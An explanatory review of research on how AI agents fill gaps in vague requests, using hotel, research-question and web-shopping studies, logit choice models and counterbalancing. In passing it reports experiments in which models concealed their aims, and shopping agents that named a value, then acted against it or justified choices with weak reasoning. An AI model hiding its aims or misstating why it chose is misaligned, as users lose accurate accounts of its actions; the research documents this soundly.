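# Varying how specific a user's instructions are to reveal the default preferences of AI agents

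## What a vague request leaves an agent to decide

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as searching websites, filling in forms and writing code, and it sometimes spends the person's money. Few people tell an agent everything that matters to them, so the agent has to decide whatever the request leaves open. Researchers study these decisions by giving agents the same task in more or less detail and recording what they choose when the detail is missing. Much of the method comes from economics, where researchers have long tried to infer what people want from what they buy.

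Take a request to book a room in New York for one night, and suppose the booking site offers these six (imaginary) hotels.

| Hotel | Area | Stars | Guest score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Midtown | 3 | 8.0 | $150 |
| B | Midtown | 4 | 8.6 | $240 |
| C | Midtown | 4 | 8.9 | $310 |
| D | Chelsea | 3 | 8.3 | $180 |
| E | Brooklyn | 4 | 8.8 | $210 |
| F | Midtown | 4 | 8.2 | $195 |

"Book me a room in New York" fits all six options. Adding "in Midtown" rules out D and E, a ceiling of $250 rules out C, and a minimum of four stars rules out A. That leaves B and F. B costs $45 more than F and has a guest score 0.4 points higher, and nothing the user has said favours either. Both are admissible options, meaning they meet every requirement the user stated. A request is underspecified when several different options would satisfy it, and this one is still underspecified after three added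 details. If the user also said "take the cheapest", only F would qualify.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had language models choose between real hotels. In one task, the options were the three-star voco Times Square South at $148 a night, with a guest score of 8.0, and the four-star Kimpton Theta at $281, with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three other models chose the cheaper room, while Gemma3 4B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. The prompt specified only a one-night stay in New York City, so either choice was acceptable. A model that keeps choosing the cheaper room over many such pairs has a default preference, which is a systematic tendency to pick one kind of acceptable option when the user has not said which to prefer.

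### Handing over a choice

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design shared by most agents that work on websites. A language model interprets the instruction and the page, a memory holds intermediate results, and tools let the model click, type and scroll. The agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it judges the task complete. The software that runs this loop and controls what the model sees is called the harness. On each pass, the agent can settle something the user left open, such as which filter to apply or when to stop looking.

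*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability as well. It also distinguishes two ways a request can be loose. The request can set a broad objective that the agent must break into parts, and it can give the agent more or less freedom in how to pursue them.

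Economists have long worried that the person who does a job may have different aims from the person who asked for it, which they call the principal-agent problem. This problem fits AI agents imperfectly. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models did conceal their aims. But an agent can book the wrong hotel even when its aims don't conflict with the user's. Two older ideas, which *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI advice, fit that case better. The first is that no contract can cover every contingency in advance, so a great deal depends on who decides the cases it leaves out. The second is the difference between formal and real authority. A user who presses "confirm" on the agent's suggestion keeps the formal authority to book, but if the agent has already ruled out four of six hotels and recommended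 one of the other two, it has made most of the decision.

Widely used benchmarks such as WebShop and WebArena do not detect this, because they check whether an agent succeeds at a set task on a website. *AcCoRD* (2026) points out that such benchmarks implicitly assume the user has stated every relevant preference at the start. If a test checks for a four-star hotel in Midtown under $250, an agent that always books B and an agent that always books F both score 100%, although F is $45 a night cheaper.

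A benchmark can use vague requests without revealing agents' default preferences. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete versions of 48 computing tasks but scored every run against the original complete task. This is the right way to measure how much damage missing information does, but it counts a sensible alternative reading as a failure. The scores therefore show how often agents miss the one intended answer, whereas a study of defaults has to record which other answers they favour.

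### The specificity ladder

A specificity ladder is a series of versions of one request, called rungs, ordered from fully specified to open. A researcher gives each rung to an agent with the same options. The New York request makes a ladder of five rungs, with one, two, three, four and six admissible hotels. Because the list of hotels never changes, any change in the booking between rungs must come from the wording or from chance, and repeated runs show how much chance contributes.

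The fully specified rung checks whether the agent can read the page. An agent that cannot find F when the user asks for the cheapest four-star room in Midtown has trouble reading the page, so its bookings on the vaguer rungs are poor evidence of what it prefers. The rung at the other end is the baseline condition, which states the goal but no value, preference or decision rule.

A researcher can take a request down a rung in three ways, and they do different things to the set of admissible options.

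- Deleting a constraint, such as the $250 ceiling, lets hotel C back in. The set grows and its edge stays sharp.
- Replacing a precise term with a general one, such as "Midtown" with "somewhere central", also tends to enlarge the set, but it blurs the edge. Chelsea may or may not count as central. If the agent books D, it may like D better, or it may simply read "central" broadly.
- Withholding the rule for choosing among what remains, here "take the cheapest", leaves every constraint in place. A constraint tests hotels one at a time, whereas a rule compares them with each other. Without it, B and F both pass and the agent has to supply a comparison of its own.

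The last of these gives the cleanest view of a default preference, since nobody can dispute which hotels were admissible.

People naturally leave out all three kinds of information. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and compared the first and last wordings of each question. In 176 pairs, the last wording contained something the first had lacked. Of the first wordings, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or place, 37% lacked precise terminology, and 33% lacked stated preferences, which included criteria and the form of the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one kind. Three people are a small sample, but the categories are useful because they come from real omissions. Wen and colleagues then deliberately removed the same kinds of information from questions,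 for instance by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers" in a medical question.

How a request is made vague matters, as well as how vague it is. Huang and colleagues made separate versions of each task in which a piece of information was either ambiguous or missing. In a file-counting task, the original request asked for an exact line count, the ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with missing information named the file but not what to produce. On average across the systems they tested, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, whether it concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. An experiment that mixes the two at the same level of vagueness therefore cannot show which one changed the agent's behavior.

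An agent could stop and ask, but often it does not. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) sorted instructions for managing computer systems into four levels of clarity. Agents acted in 72.3% of runs at the clearest level and 58.5% at the vaguest, where even the most cautious system acted in 36.4% of runs.

Acting on a guess sometimes works. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied requirements that a developer might forget to write down, such as a travel assistant's duty to remind users about visas. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. These older models, which included GPT-4o, did much better on format requirements than on requirements that apply only in special circumstances. *AcCoRD* notes that users sometimes hold a preference back and sometimes don't form one until they see the options, in which case the agent may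 have nothing to guess correctly.

### From choices to numbers

A single booking is weak evidence of what an agent prefers. If the agent books B, it may have done so because of the guest score, the name, or chance. Researchers therefore present many pairs of options with varying attributes and fit a logit choice model, a regression that estimates how much each attribute raises or lowers the odds that the agent picks an option.

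The model gives each option a score, which economists call its utility. Suppose an agent's choices imply a weight of −0.02 for each dollar and +3 for each point of guest score. Then:

- utility of B = (−0.02 × 240) + (3 × 8.6) = 21.0
- utility of F = (−0.02 × 195) + (3 × 8.2) = 20.7

Only the difference matters, here d = 0.3 in favour of B. The logit formula turns it into a probability:

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)) ≈ 0.57

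So the agent would book B in about 57% of such cases. Dividing the two weights, 3 by 0.02, shows that the agent would pay $150 for one more point of guest score. At that rate, B's extra 0.4 points are worth $60 but cost only $45, so the agent slightly prefers B.

A second agent has both weights ten times as large. Its willingness to pay is still $150, but d rises to 3 and the probability that it chooses B rises to 95%. It is more decisive, meaning that it makes the same trade-off far more consistently. An analyst who compared only the two agents' price weights would wrongly conclude that the second cares ten times as much about saving money relative to quality.

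The economist Daniel McFadden developed this model in the 1970s. According to the scientific background to his economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2018), earlier psychologists had treated individual choice as random in itself, whereas McFadden assumed that each person picks what is best for them and that the randomness represents whatever the analyst cannot see. His interpretation suits language models rather well. Kireyev ran the hotel tasks at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always produces its most probable next word, so most of the scatter in the bookings comes from features of the task that the equation leaves out. The basic model also makes the strong assumption that the odds of B against F stay the same when a third hotel is added, which is hard to believe if the new hotel is nearly a copy of F.

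### Swapping the order

Agents sometimes choose an option more or less often only because of where it appears on the page, which is called a position effect. Suppose the agent above adds 1 to the utility of whichever hotel comes first. With B on top, d is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 and the agent books B 79% of the time. With F on top, d is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and B's share falls to 33%. A researcher who tested only one order would therefore report a preference for whichever hotel was on top.

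Showing the options in both orders makes it possible to separate the effect of the hotels from the effect of position. The average of 1.3 and −0.7 is 0.3, which is the effect of the hotels, and half the difference between them is 1, which is the effect of position. Showing the same options in different orders to separate these effects is called counterbalancing. Two options need only one swap, but three have six possible orders. Kireyev scored every task a second time with the options swapped and included a separate regression term for the effect of being listed first. In five of the 28 models, this effect was so strong that no usable preference could be estimated.

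### What a choice can reveal

Inferring preferences from choices in this way is called revealed preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states from the theory. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), if someone chooses X from a set that also contains Y, then X is at least as good as Y for that person. But the same choice can have several causes. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks candidate A. An observer concludes that the person thinks A is the better candidate, when the person actually never reads the files and always takes the top one.

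Counterbalancing would expose that chooser, but it rules out only one rival explanation. An agent that books B in both orders may give heavy weight to guest scores. It may also treat a high price as a sign of a better room, or guess that someone who insists on four stars is travelling on expenses. The last two are beliefs about the hotel and the user, and choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that the notion of revealed preference is so unclear that economists should give it up.

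A model can predict choices accurately even if it is wrong about their causes. McFadden's model predicted that San Francisco's new BART railway would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. Yet he admitted in ACCESS Magazine that his team had been right partly for the wrong reasons, since it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. A model fitted to an agent's bookings can likewise be useful for predicting what the agent will buy, even if it is wrong about why. Some philosophers hold that machines have no states of mind, and hence no preferences in the full sense, but even on that view their behaviour can show a pattern of choice. "Default preference" here means such a pattern, whatever its cause.

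The research often describes the possible causes of a choice as values, preferences or heuristics. A value, such as frugality, is a relatively stable principle about what is desirable that guides choices across situations. A preference ranks one option above another in a particular context, as when someone wants the cheaper of two hotels for a short stay. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that uses little of the available information. Rubinstein and Salant describe Herbert Simon's example, satisficing, in which the chooser goes down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. If F were at the top of the list, a frugal agent, an agent that prefers cheap hotels and a satisficing agent could all book it. Moving F to the bottom would distinguish the satisficing agent from the other two, but distinguishing those two from each other would require a different kind of purchase, such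 as shoes.

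## Research questions stripped of one detail at a time

A deep research agent takes a question, searches the web repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. If the question is vague, the agent has to decide what the report will be about, and the reader may not notice that it did. Wen and colleagues built the most explicit specificity ladder for such agents, UNDERSPEC-DR, from the researchers' questions described above.

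The three researchers used the public demo of DR Tulu, an open research agent. The demo did not support conversation, so whenever a report disappointed them they wrote a new, self-contained question. This gave 203 pairs of first and final wordings, and in all but 27 the final wording added information. Two of the authors labelled the additions independently, then merged their labels into three categories: scope, terminology and preferences. The researchers shared only the questions that needed more than one attempt, so the percentages given earlier for each category cover omissions that spoiled a report and exclude vague questions that DR Tulu happened to interpret correctly.

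### Rewriting the questions

Each category became a rewriting operator, an instruction to a language model (here GPT-5.4 mini) to remove one kind of detail and keep the rest.

- The scope operator deletes limits such as period, place, population or setting. A question about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, loses the words saying that the bleeding follows tonsil surgery.
- The terminology operator swaps a precise term for a general one, so that the species *Duddingtonia flagrans* becomes "a fungus".
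- The preference operator deletes what the user said about the answer itself, such as a request to compare strengths and weaknesses.

These operators resemble the three ways of loosening the hotel request, except that the preference operator also removes wishes about format. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini check which kinds of detail each question contained, then ran only the relevant operators. They applied the procedure to 500 questions from ResearchQA, three subsets of ScholarQA-Bench and all 100 questions from DeepResearch Bench. A question could have up to three single-detail versions, which share a rung of the ladder, and a joint version on the bottom rung.

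In the formal definition, the joint version applies every relevant operator at once. In practice, the model followed a separate prompt to remove "all the important details", and the counts suggest that this removed more than the three operators together would have. ResearchQA yielded 499 joint versions but only 539 single-detail versions. If every question with a joint version had at least one single-detail version, then at least 459 of them had exactly one. For those questions, the joint version should have been about as vague as the single-detail one, yet the agents did far worse on it.

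To check that the rewrites resembled real vague questions, Wen and colleagues ran the operators on the researchers' own final wordings. They paired each of the 486 results with the first wording that the researcher had typed, and asked GPT-4o which of the two a machine had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another with the order within the pairs reshuffled, compared with 50% for guessing. Luck would very rarely produce 58% on 486 independent pairs, so GPT-4o probably detected faint signs of machine writing. The test concerns style, so a rewrite could pass it even if the operator had removed the wrong detail.

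Two authors therefore each checked half of the benchmark rewrites by hand, to see whether each rewrite removed only the intended detail and still read naturally. They revised 6% of the rewrites to sound more natural and 8% because a technical term was still too recognisable.

### What a missing detail costs

Three agents answered every version: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch (another model trained specifically for research) and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the reports against each benchmark's rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. The effect of a rewrite is the average paired change in score:

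Δ = E[ S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q) ]

Here q is the complete question, q′ is the vaguer version, a(·) is the agent's report, and S(·; q) is a report's score against the complete question. E is the average over all questions the operator applies to. For the question about tonsil surgery, DR Tulu scored 83 out of 100 with the complete wording and 42 without the surgical setting, a change of about −42 points before rounding.

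The same rubric applies to both reports because the user's need stays the same when the wording changes. If each report were graded against the question the agent received, a report on the wrong kind of bleeding could earn full marks. As with AM-Bench, the drawback is that a sensible reading of the vague question counts as a loss. Δ measures how far the agent missed the user's need, but finding out what it chose instead requires reading the report. For example, when the question left out the surgical setting, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood.

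The table gives average scores out of 100. Italics mark differences from the complete question that were not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | Vague terms | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 79.1 | *69.4* | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
| | Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
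| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 47.7 | *50.4* | *43.1* | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| | Tongyi | 43.8 | *41.4* | 35.7 | *39.5* | 20.7 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | *49.5* | *48.9* | *49.6* | 37.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| | Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | *38.7* | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |

Scope and terminology mattered most. Removing preferences usually hurt the answers less, perhaps partly because a rubric that checks for facts barely penalizes an answer for lacking a comparison. Only 27 ResearchQA questions stated a preference, so the figures in the preferences column are rough.

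Averages also obscure cases where removing details did no harm. When "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" became "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent", DR Tulu still discussed sodium hydroxide and zeolites, and its score rose from 59 to 84. When "a fungus" replaced the species name, its score fell from 75 to 25. An agent can recover a missing detail when one answer is much more likely than the others, but "a fungus" could refer to any of a great many species.

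Wen and colleagues conclude that stronger research agents are generally more sensitive to vagueness, because agents that scored higher on complete questions lost more points on joint ones. Their figures only partly support this. On ResearchQA, Tongyi lost the most points, but GPT-5.4 lost the largest share of its score (65%, compared with 60% for Tongyi). On ScholarQA-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored highest on complete questions but lost the fewest points.

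Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, did not change significantly on the joint versions. It went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Tongyi's reports have no explicit citations. A user who checks the citations therefore gets no warning that the report answers a different question.

### Tracing the search terms

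When an agent fills in a detail the user left out, it may have found the detail while reading or learned it in training. Query provenance distinguishes these cases by assigning each word of a search query to the first place it occurs: the user's question, the agent's earlier searches, or the documents it has retrieved. Words found in none of these are untraced, and Wen and colleagues attribute them to the model's own knowledge.

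Suppose a user asks about "nebulized tranexamic acid for bleeding" and the agent first searches for "nebulized tranexamic acid hemoptysis". Three of the four search words come from the user, and the fourth, "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood), is untraced. Across the experiment, vaguer questions lowered the share of search words that came from the user and usually raised the untraced share. Removing scope raised the untraced share more consistently than blurring terminology did, and removing preferences had no significant effect.

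The model seems to be filling the gap with its prior, meaning what training has led it to expect, but part of the shift is automatic. Deleting a word from the question makes that word untraceable to the user even if the agent's searches stay exactly the same. If the agent had responded to the shortened question by searching for "nebulized tranexamic acid tonsillectomy", it would have guessed the user's meaning correctly, but one word in four would still be untraced. All four words would trace to the user if the same search had followed the complete question.

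How the agents used what they read is better evidence. On the joint versions, all three retrieved more documents they had not seen before, but the share of new search words that appeared in documents already retrieved did not rise, and for DR Tulu and Tongyi it fell significantly. So the agents do not seem to have filled the gap from their sources.

That measure comes from *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), which analyzed 14 million search requests by agents. About 54% of new search words had appeared in earlier results. The measure counts only exact words, so it misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the document prompted the search. Provenance has the same limits, and it also cannot show whether a guess was wrong or whether the agent would make it again. A researcher would have to run the vague question many times to establish a default preference, counting how often the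 agent supplied each setting, species or period.

### Letting the agent ask

An agent that lacks a detail can ask for it. Wen and colleagues did not warn the agents that questions might be incomplete, and they sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing that something was missing. On the joint ResearchQA questions, DR Tulu showed no sign of noticing in 87% of responses, Tongyi in 93% and GPT-5.4 in 74%. GPT-5.4 asked the user in 18% of responses, and the other two in about 1% or less. Nobody answered the agents, so a response that asked a reasonable question was probably scored as a poor report. This cannot explain much of the loss. Even if every response that asked had scored zero, GPT-5.4's other joint-version reports would average only about 26, against 61 for complete questions.

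Deleting a detail from a research question often left little for an agent to notice. A question about tranexamic acid that omits the tonsil surgery, for example, is still a good question, only broader. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks, tried to screen out such cases. Its example is "find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes a valid new task once the ages are gone. In its tasks, vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong guesses, whereas a deletion could make the gap visible. For research questions the pattern was reversed, and agents generally acknowledged a gap more often after a term was blurred than after scope was deleted. The difference makes sense if acknowledging a gap depends on whether the remaining request can stand on its own.

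A model can also notice a gap without mentioning it. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models can often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but rarely reveal this in their ordinary answers. They were also less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved documents, which a deep research agent works with most of the time, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

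Letting an agent ask questions changes what an experiment on defaults measures. Suppose that, with the two hotels left in the New York example, B at $240 and F at $195, an agent that can't ask books B in 60 runs out of 100. When it can ask, it does so in 50 runs and books B in 15 of the other 50. B's share of the bookings made without asking has dropped from 60% to 30%, perhaps because the agent asks when it is inclined to spend more, and not because it has become more frugal. Researchers therefore have to count questions as a separate outcome and compare runs with and without the option to ask. They also have to separate out bookings made after a reply, which mostly reflect the reply and not the agent's default.

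Most of these studies use a language model to play the user, so its replies also need to be controlled. If it says more than it was asked, it could reveal the missing details. The simulated shopper in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives one fact per question, volunteers nothing, and says it has no preference when asked about something outside its instructions. That last answer is useful for studying defaults because the agent must still choose but has less reason to think the user has an unstated preference.

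Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, measured how much less an agent guesses when it is told to ask. They took 1,142 ambiguous factual questions and made a separate simulated user for each meaning, 3,649 in all. An agent that always read each question the same way would suit 31% of these users. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 made no wrong assumption and asked no needless question in 32% of conversations, about what a fixed reading would produce. On two other benchmarks, it did worse than a fixed reading would. Telling it to ask about ambiguities cut its wrong assumptions on the factual questions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations also grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, with many repeated questions, and final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%.

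Well-chosen clarifying questions help research agents more than their built-in ones do. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) removed explicit constraints from DeepResearch Bench questions and gave the vaguer questions to OpenAI's Deep Research. Its reports scored 36.6 with no clarification, 40.3 with the product's built-in clarifying questions and 44.9 with questions from a small model trained to ask them. The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the simulated user's hidden wishes came partly from the rubrics used to grade the reports.

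How often an agent asks questions depends on what it is told about the user's availability. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same tasks under two conditions. It asked 266 questions when told that the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. An agent will therefore guess more often if the baseline condition mentions a busy user.

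Clarifying questions help least with the choices where an agent's defaults matter most. When Huang and colleagues left a task's restrictions vague or unstated, agents finished almost as often as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. To estimate the benefit of clarification, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the agent's average result on the fully specified task. By this estimate, clarification recovered unfinished work but left most of the violations in place, since an agent that can finish has little reason to stop and ask.

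Shopping is similar, because some product nearly always fits. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details such as colour and material from half of a set of shopping requests. Agents were told to rate how complete each request was and ask for clarification if it was incomplete. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on roughly a tenth of the stripped requests, while GLM-4.7, with the same prompt, asked on 83%.

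### Users who do not know yet

A question is useful only if the user can answer it. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may have no view on lug depth (the depth of the tread) because they have never heard of it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) divide product features into those a buyer can judge when asked, those that require seeing examples, and those that require an explanation. They asked 25 people ten questions each about a sweater, and nobody could answer all ten without help. When people asked for examples, they then stated a preference 85% of the time, compared with 75% when they asked for an explanation.

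The same researchers tested shopping agents on simulated buyers with this mixture of features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to draw out the preferences over five turns, it led the buyer to choose the right item only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with buyers who could answer any question, and 27.7% with buyers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The models asked many questions and showed many products, but almost never explained a technical feature. The shopping tasks in *AcCoRD* show a similar gap. Agents scored between 0.71 and 0.84 on firm preferences that the user had left out, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that form only when the agent mentions a feature.

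Such a buyer has no existing preference for the agent's default to match, and the default can help create one. An agent that favours cheap boots will show them to the buyer, who will learn what matters from those examples. Saracay and colleagues could not observe this effect in their simulation because each simulated buyer had a fixed target item from the start, so the agent's examples could reveal a preference but not change it.

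## Web tasks with a value, a preference or neither

On a shopping site, an agent buys what it guesses the user wants, and a researcher can compare that purchase with everything else on sale. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used this to study what agents favour by default. They concluded that web agents "operate within their own emergent value landscape" rather than acting as neutral optimisers, and that without guidance the agents leaned towards frugality and conformity.

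Part of this conclusion is true almost by definition, since an agent told only to "buy milk" has to choose a carton somehow. The claim worth testing is that agents rank products in much the same way across tasks and that this ranking amounts to two recognisable values.

### Six copied websites

The 14 tasks took place on copies of six well-known websites.

| Copy | Original | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
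| RiverBuy | Amazon | Buy milk; buy headphones; buy shoes |
| Flight | Google Flights | Fly from Chicago to Los Angeles; fly from Chicago to Singapore |
| Grumble | Yelp | Pick a coffee shop to work from; pick a restaurant for dinner |
| Zoomcar | Avis | Rent a car for a weekend trip, a family vacation or off-road driving |
| StayScape | Airbnb | Book a week in Honolulu for two; book a business trip to New York |
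| Dwellio | Zillow | Buy a condo near San Francisco; buy a house near Chicago |

Gebreegziabher and colleagues filled the copies with listings from the original sites. Using copies avoided the bot checks on live sites and stopped advertisements and recommendations from changing between runs. Four agents attempted the tasks. Three were language models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1) that controlled a browser through the open-source library Browser Use, and the fourth was OpenAI's web agent, Operator. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the others came out in 2025.

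### A user called Sarah

In the value condition, the prompt described the user as Sarah, a 30-year-old who values, for example, frugality in her daily life. It also contained a definition of the value, a request that the agent report how it was thinking about the value, and an instruction not to make up other values. The preference condition used the same template with a more concrete preference, such as one for vegan products, in place of the value. The baseline prompt contained only the task.

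The six values were universalism (concern for all people and for nature), frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition and innovation. The six preferences were cost savings, vegan products, luxury, self-service, health and support for local businesses. Gebreegziabher and colleagues based the values on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists ten basic values that people recognise across cultures. His list includes universalism, conformity and tradition but not frugality, whose definition they took from consumer research.

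The shoe task illustrates the three conditions, which differ in how specific the instructions are. In the least specific, the agent only has to buy a pair of shoes. In the second, Sarah values frugality, defined as restraint in acquiring goods and resourceful use of what one already has. The agent must still decide whether to buy the cheapest pair or one that will last ten years. In the most specific, Sarah wants cost savings, defined as a measurable reduction in spending, so the agent can go straight to the discount filter.

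But the conditions also differ in the kind of guidance they give. The value of frugality is close to the preference for cost savings, whereas no preference corresponds to innovation. The preferences also work in different ways. An agent can check whether a single carton of milk is vegan, but it has to compare products to judge which are luxury. "Self-service" hardly narrowed the agents' choices, because they mostly assumed that doing the task online satisfied it.

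The guided runs also included a persona, Sarah, who was absent from the baseline. One agent, told that Sarah was health-conscious, reasoned that it should look for women's shoes because she was a 30-year-old woman. Her sex has nothing to do with health consciousness. A difference between guided and baseline runs could therefore come from the persona, the definition or the request for explanations, as well as from the value. A cleaner baseline would have kept Sarah and removed only what she valued.

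### How far guidance steered the agents

Gebreegziabher and colleagues discarded runs that never reached the final page, which left 427, or about 76%. Of these, 220 had a value, 152 had a preference and 55 were baseline runs.

To see whether guidance changed how agents moved around a site, they broke each run into pairs of consecutive actions. A run that searches, filters and selects has two pairs, search–filter and filter–select. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every two runs, which ranges from 0 for no shared pairs to 1 for the same pairs in the same proportions. When no pair occurs twice within a run, the formula is:

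similarity = shared pairs / √(pairs in run 1 × pairs in run 2)

If another run searches, filters, scrolls and selects, it has three pairs and shares one with the run above, so their similarity is 1/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.41. The average similarity was 0.17 between runs with the same guidance and 0.08 between runs with different guidance. Guidance had some effect on the agents' actions, but even runs with the same guidance were not very similar.

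Agents tended to explore more when given a value. When Sarah valued tradition, DeepSeek searched for cafés and read the descriptions for signs of family ownership. Agents given a preference acted more quickly and literally, as when GPT-4o typed "discount headphones" and applied a price filter. Agents could also more easily use weak reasoning to claim that a choice satisfied a value. Some reasoned that organic milk was innovative, and others took a brand's durability as a sign of universalism.

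Runs whose outcome matched the guidance took 1.77 more steps on average than runs whose outcome went against it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues call this a medium-to-large effect and report that it explains 13% of the variation. However, their test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies a share of only (2 × 6.53) / (2 × 6.53 + 424), or about 3%, so longer runs were only weakly associated with better matches.

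A simpler experiment confirms that a little guidance can redirect an agent. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, opened two product pages in separate browser tabs and told agents to add the best product to the cart. They also tested six models with a short statement about the user added, such as "The user is on a tight budget." These agents then chose by the attribute in the statement and largely ignored the others, even when the product they chose was much worse on those. This experiment had no Sarah and no definition, so the statement itself must have caused the change.

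### Purchases without guidance

In the baseline condition, Gebreegziabher and colleagues measured the price percentile of each purchase among the products on offer. A percentile near 0 means the agent bought one of the cheapest products, and random purchases would average about 50.

| Product | Average price percentile | Purchases in the cheapest 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 9.4 | 100% |
| Milk | 27.7 | 100% |
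| Shoes | 41.8 | 50% |

The agents often justified these purchases with remarks about affordability or discounts. When price cues were unclear or missing, they tended to rely on ratings instead, with comments such as "this product looks fine and has ratings". Star ratings and bestseller badges also seemed to prompt them to stop searching and buy. Gebreegziabher and colleagues inferred from these patterns that the agents valued frugality and conformity by default. The remarks may not reveal the real causes of the choices, since agents in the same study sometimes named a value and then acted against it.

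Baseline runs also took fewer steps than guided ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards efficiency and suggest, without testing it, that training rewards models for finishing quickly. A simpler explanation for at least some of the difference is that guided tasks require more checking. An agent looking for a family-owned café has to check who owns it, while an agent looking for any café does not. The mix of tasks may also have differed, because each value and preference appeared only in tasks where it applied.

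### Badges that shorten the search

In six of the 14 tasks, some listings had promotional badges for discounts, bestsellers or popular choices. The table gives the average number of steps in guided runs, where a step is one round of reasoning and action. Italics mark pairs whose difference was not statistically significant.

| Agent | Value, no badges | Value, badges | Preference, no badges | Preference, badges |
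|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 | 5.08 | 2.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 | 5.45 | 3.25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 | 4.55 | 2.67 |
| Operator | *4.62* | *3.83* | *4.86* | *3.50* |

With badges on the page, GPT-4o needed fewer than half as many steps to act on one of Sarah's values. But the tasks with badges were different from the tasks without them, and some tasks were shorter anyway. Buying something on RiverBuy, for example, took fewer steps than renting a car. Badges were still associated with fewer steps in a regression that controlled for the model and the type of task. Running every task both with and without badges would have been more convincing.

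The agents' purchases are more revealing than their speed. When Sarah valued frugality, agents shopping for headphones consistently took the first pair with a discount badge, although comparable pairs without a badge cost less. In one run, the agent considered a pair reduced from $107.99 to $89.99 and called it good value. An agent that follows discount badges will often seem frugal, but it will overspend whenever the cheapest product has no badge.

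### Cheap, or only first in the list

The evidence for frugality at baseline is limited. The price analysis covers three products from one shop and leaves out flights, cars, hotels and homes, where price matters most. There were 55 baseline runs, and four agents attempting each of the 14 tasks once would produce 56, so each percentile in the table may be based on about four purchases.

The shoe purchases barely support a preference for low prices. Half of them fell in the cheapest quarter of the range, but the average percentile was 41.8, so the other half must have averaged above the 58th percentile, which is more expensive than a random choice. The agents spent $44.26 on average, below the $50.09 average for all suitable shoes, but a few expensive pairs can raise the average price above what most pairs cost.

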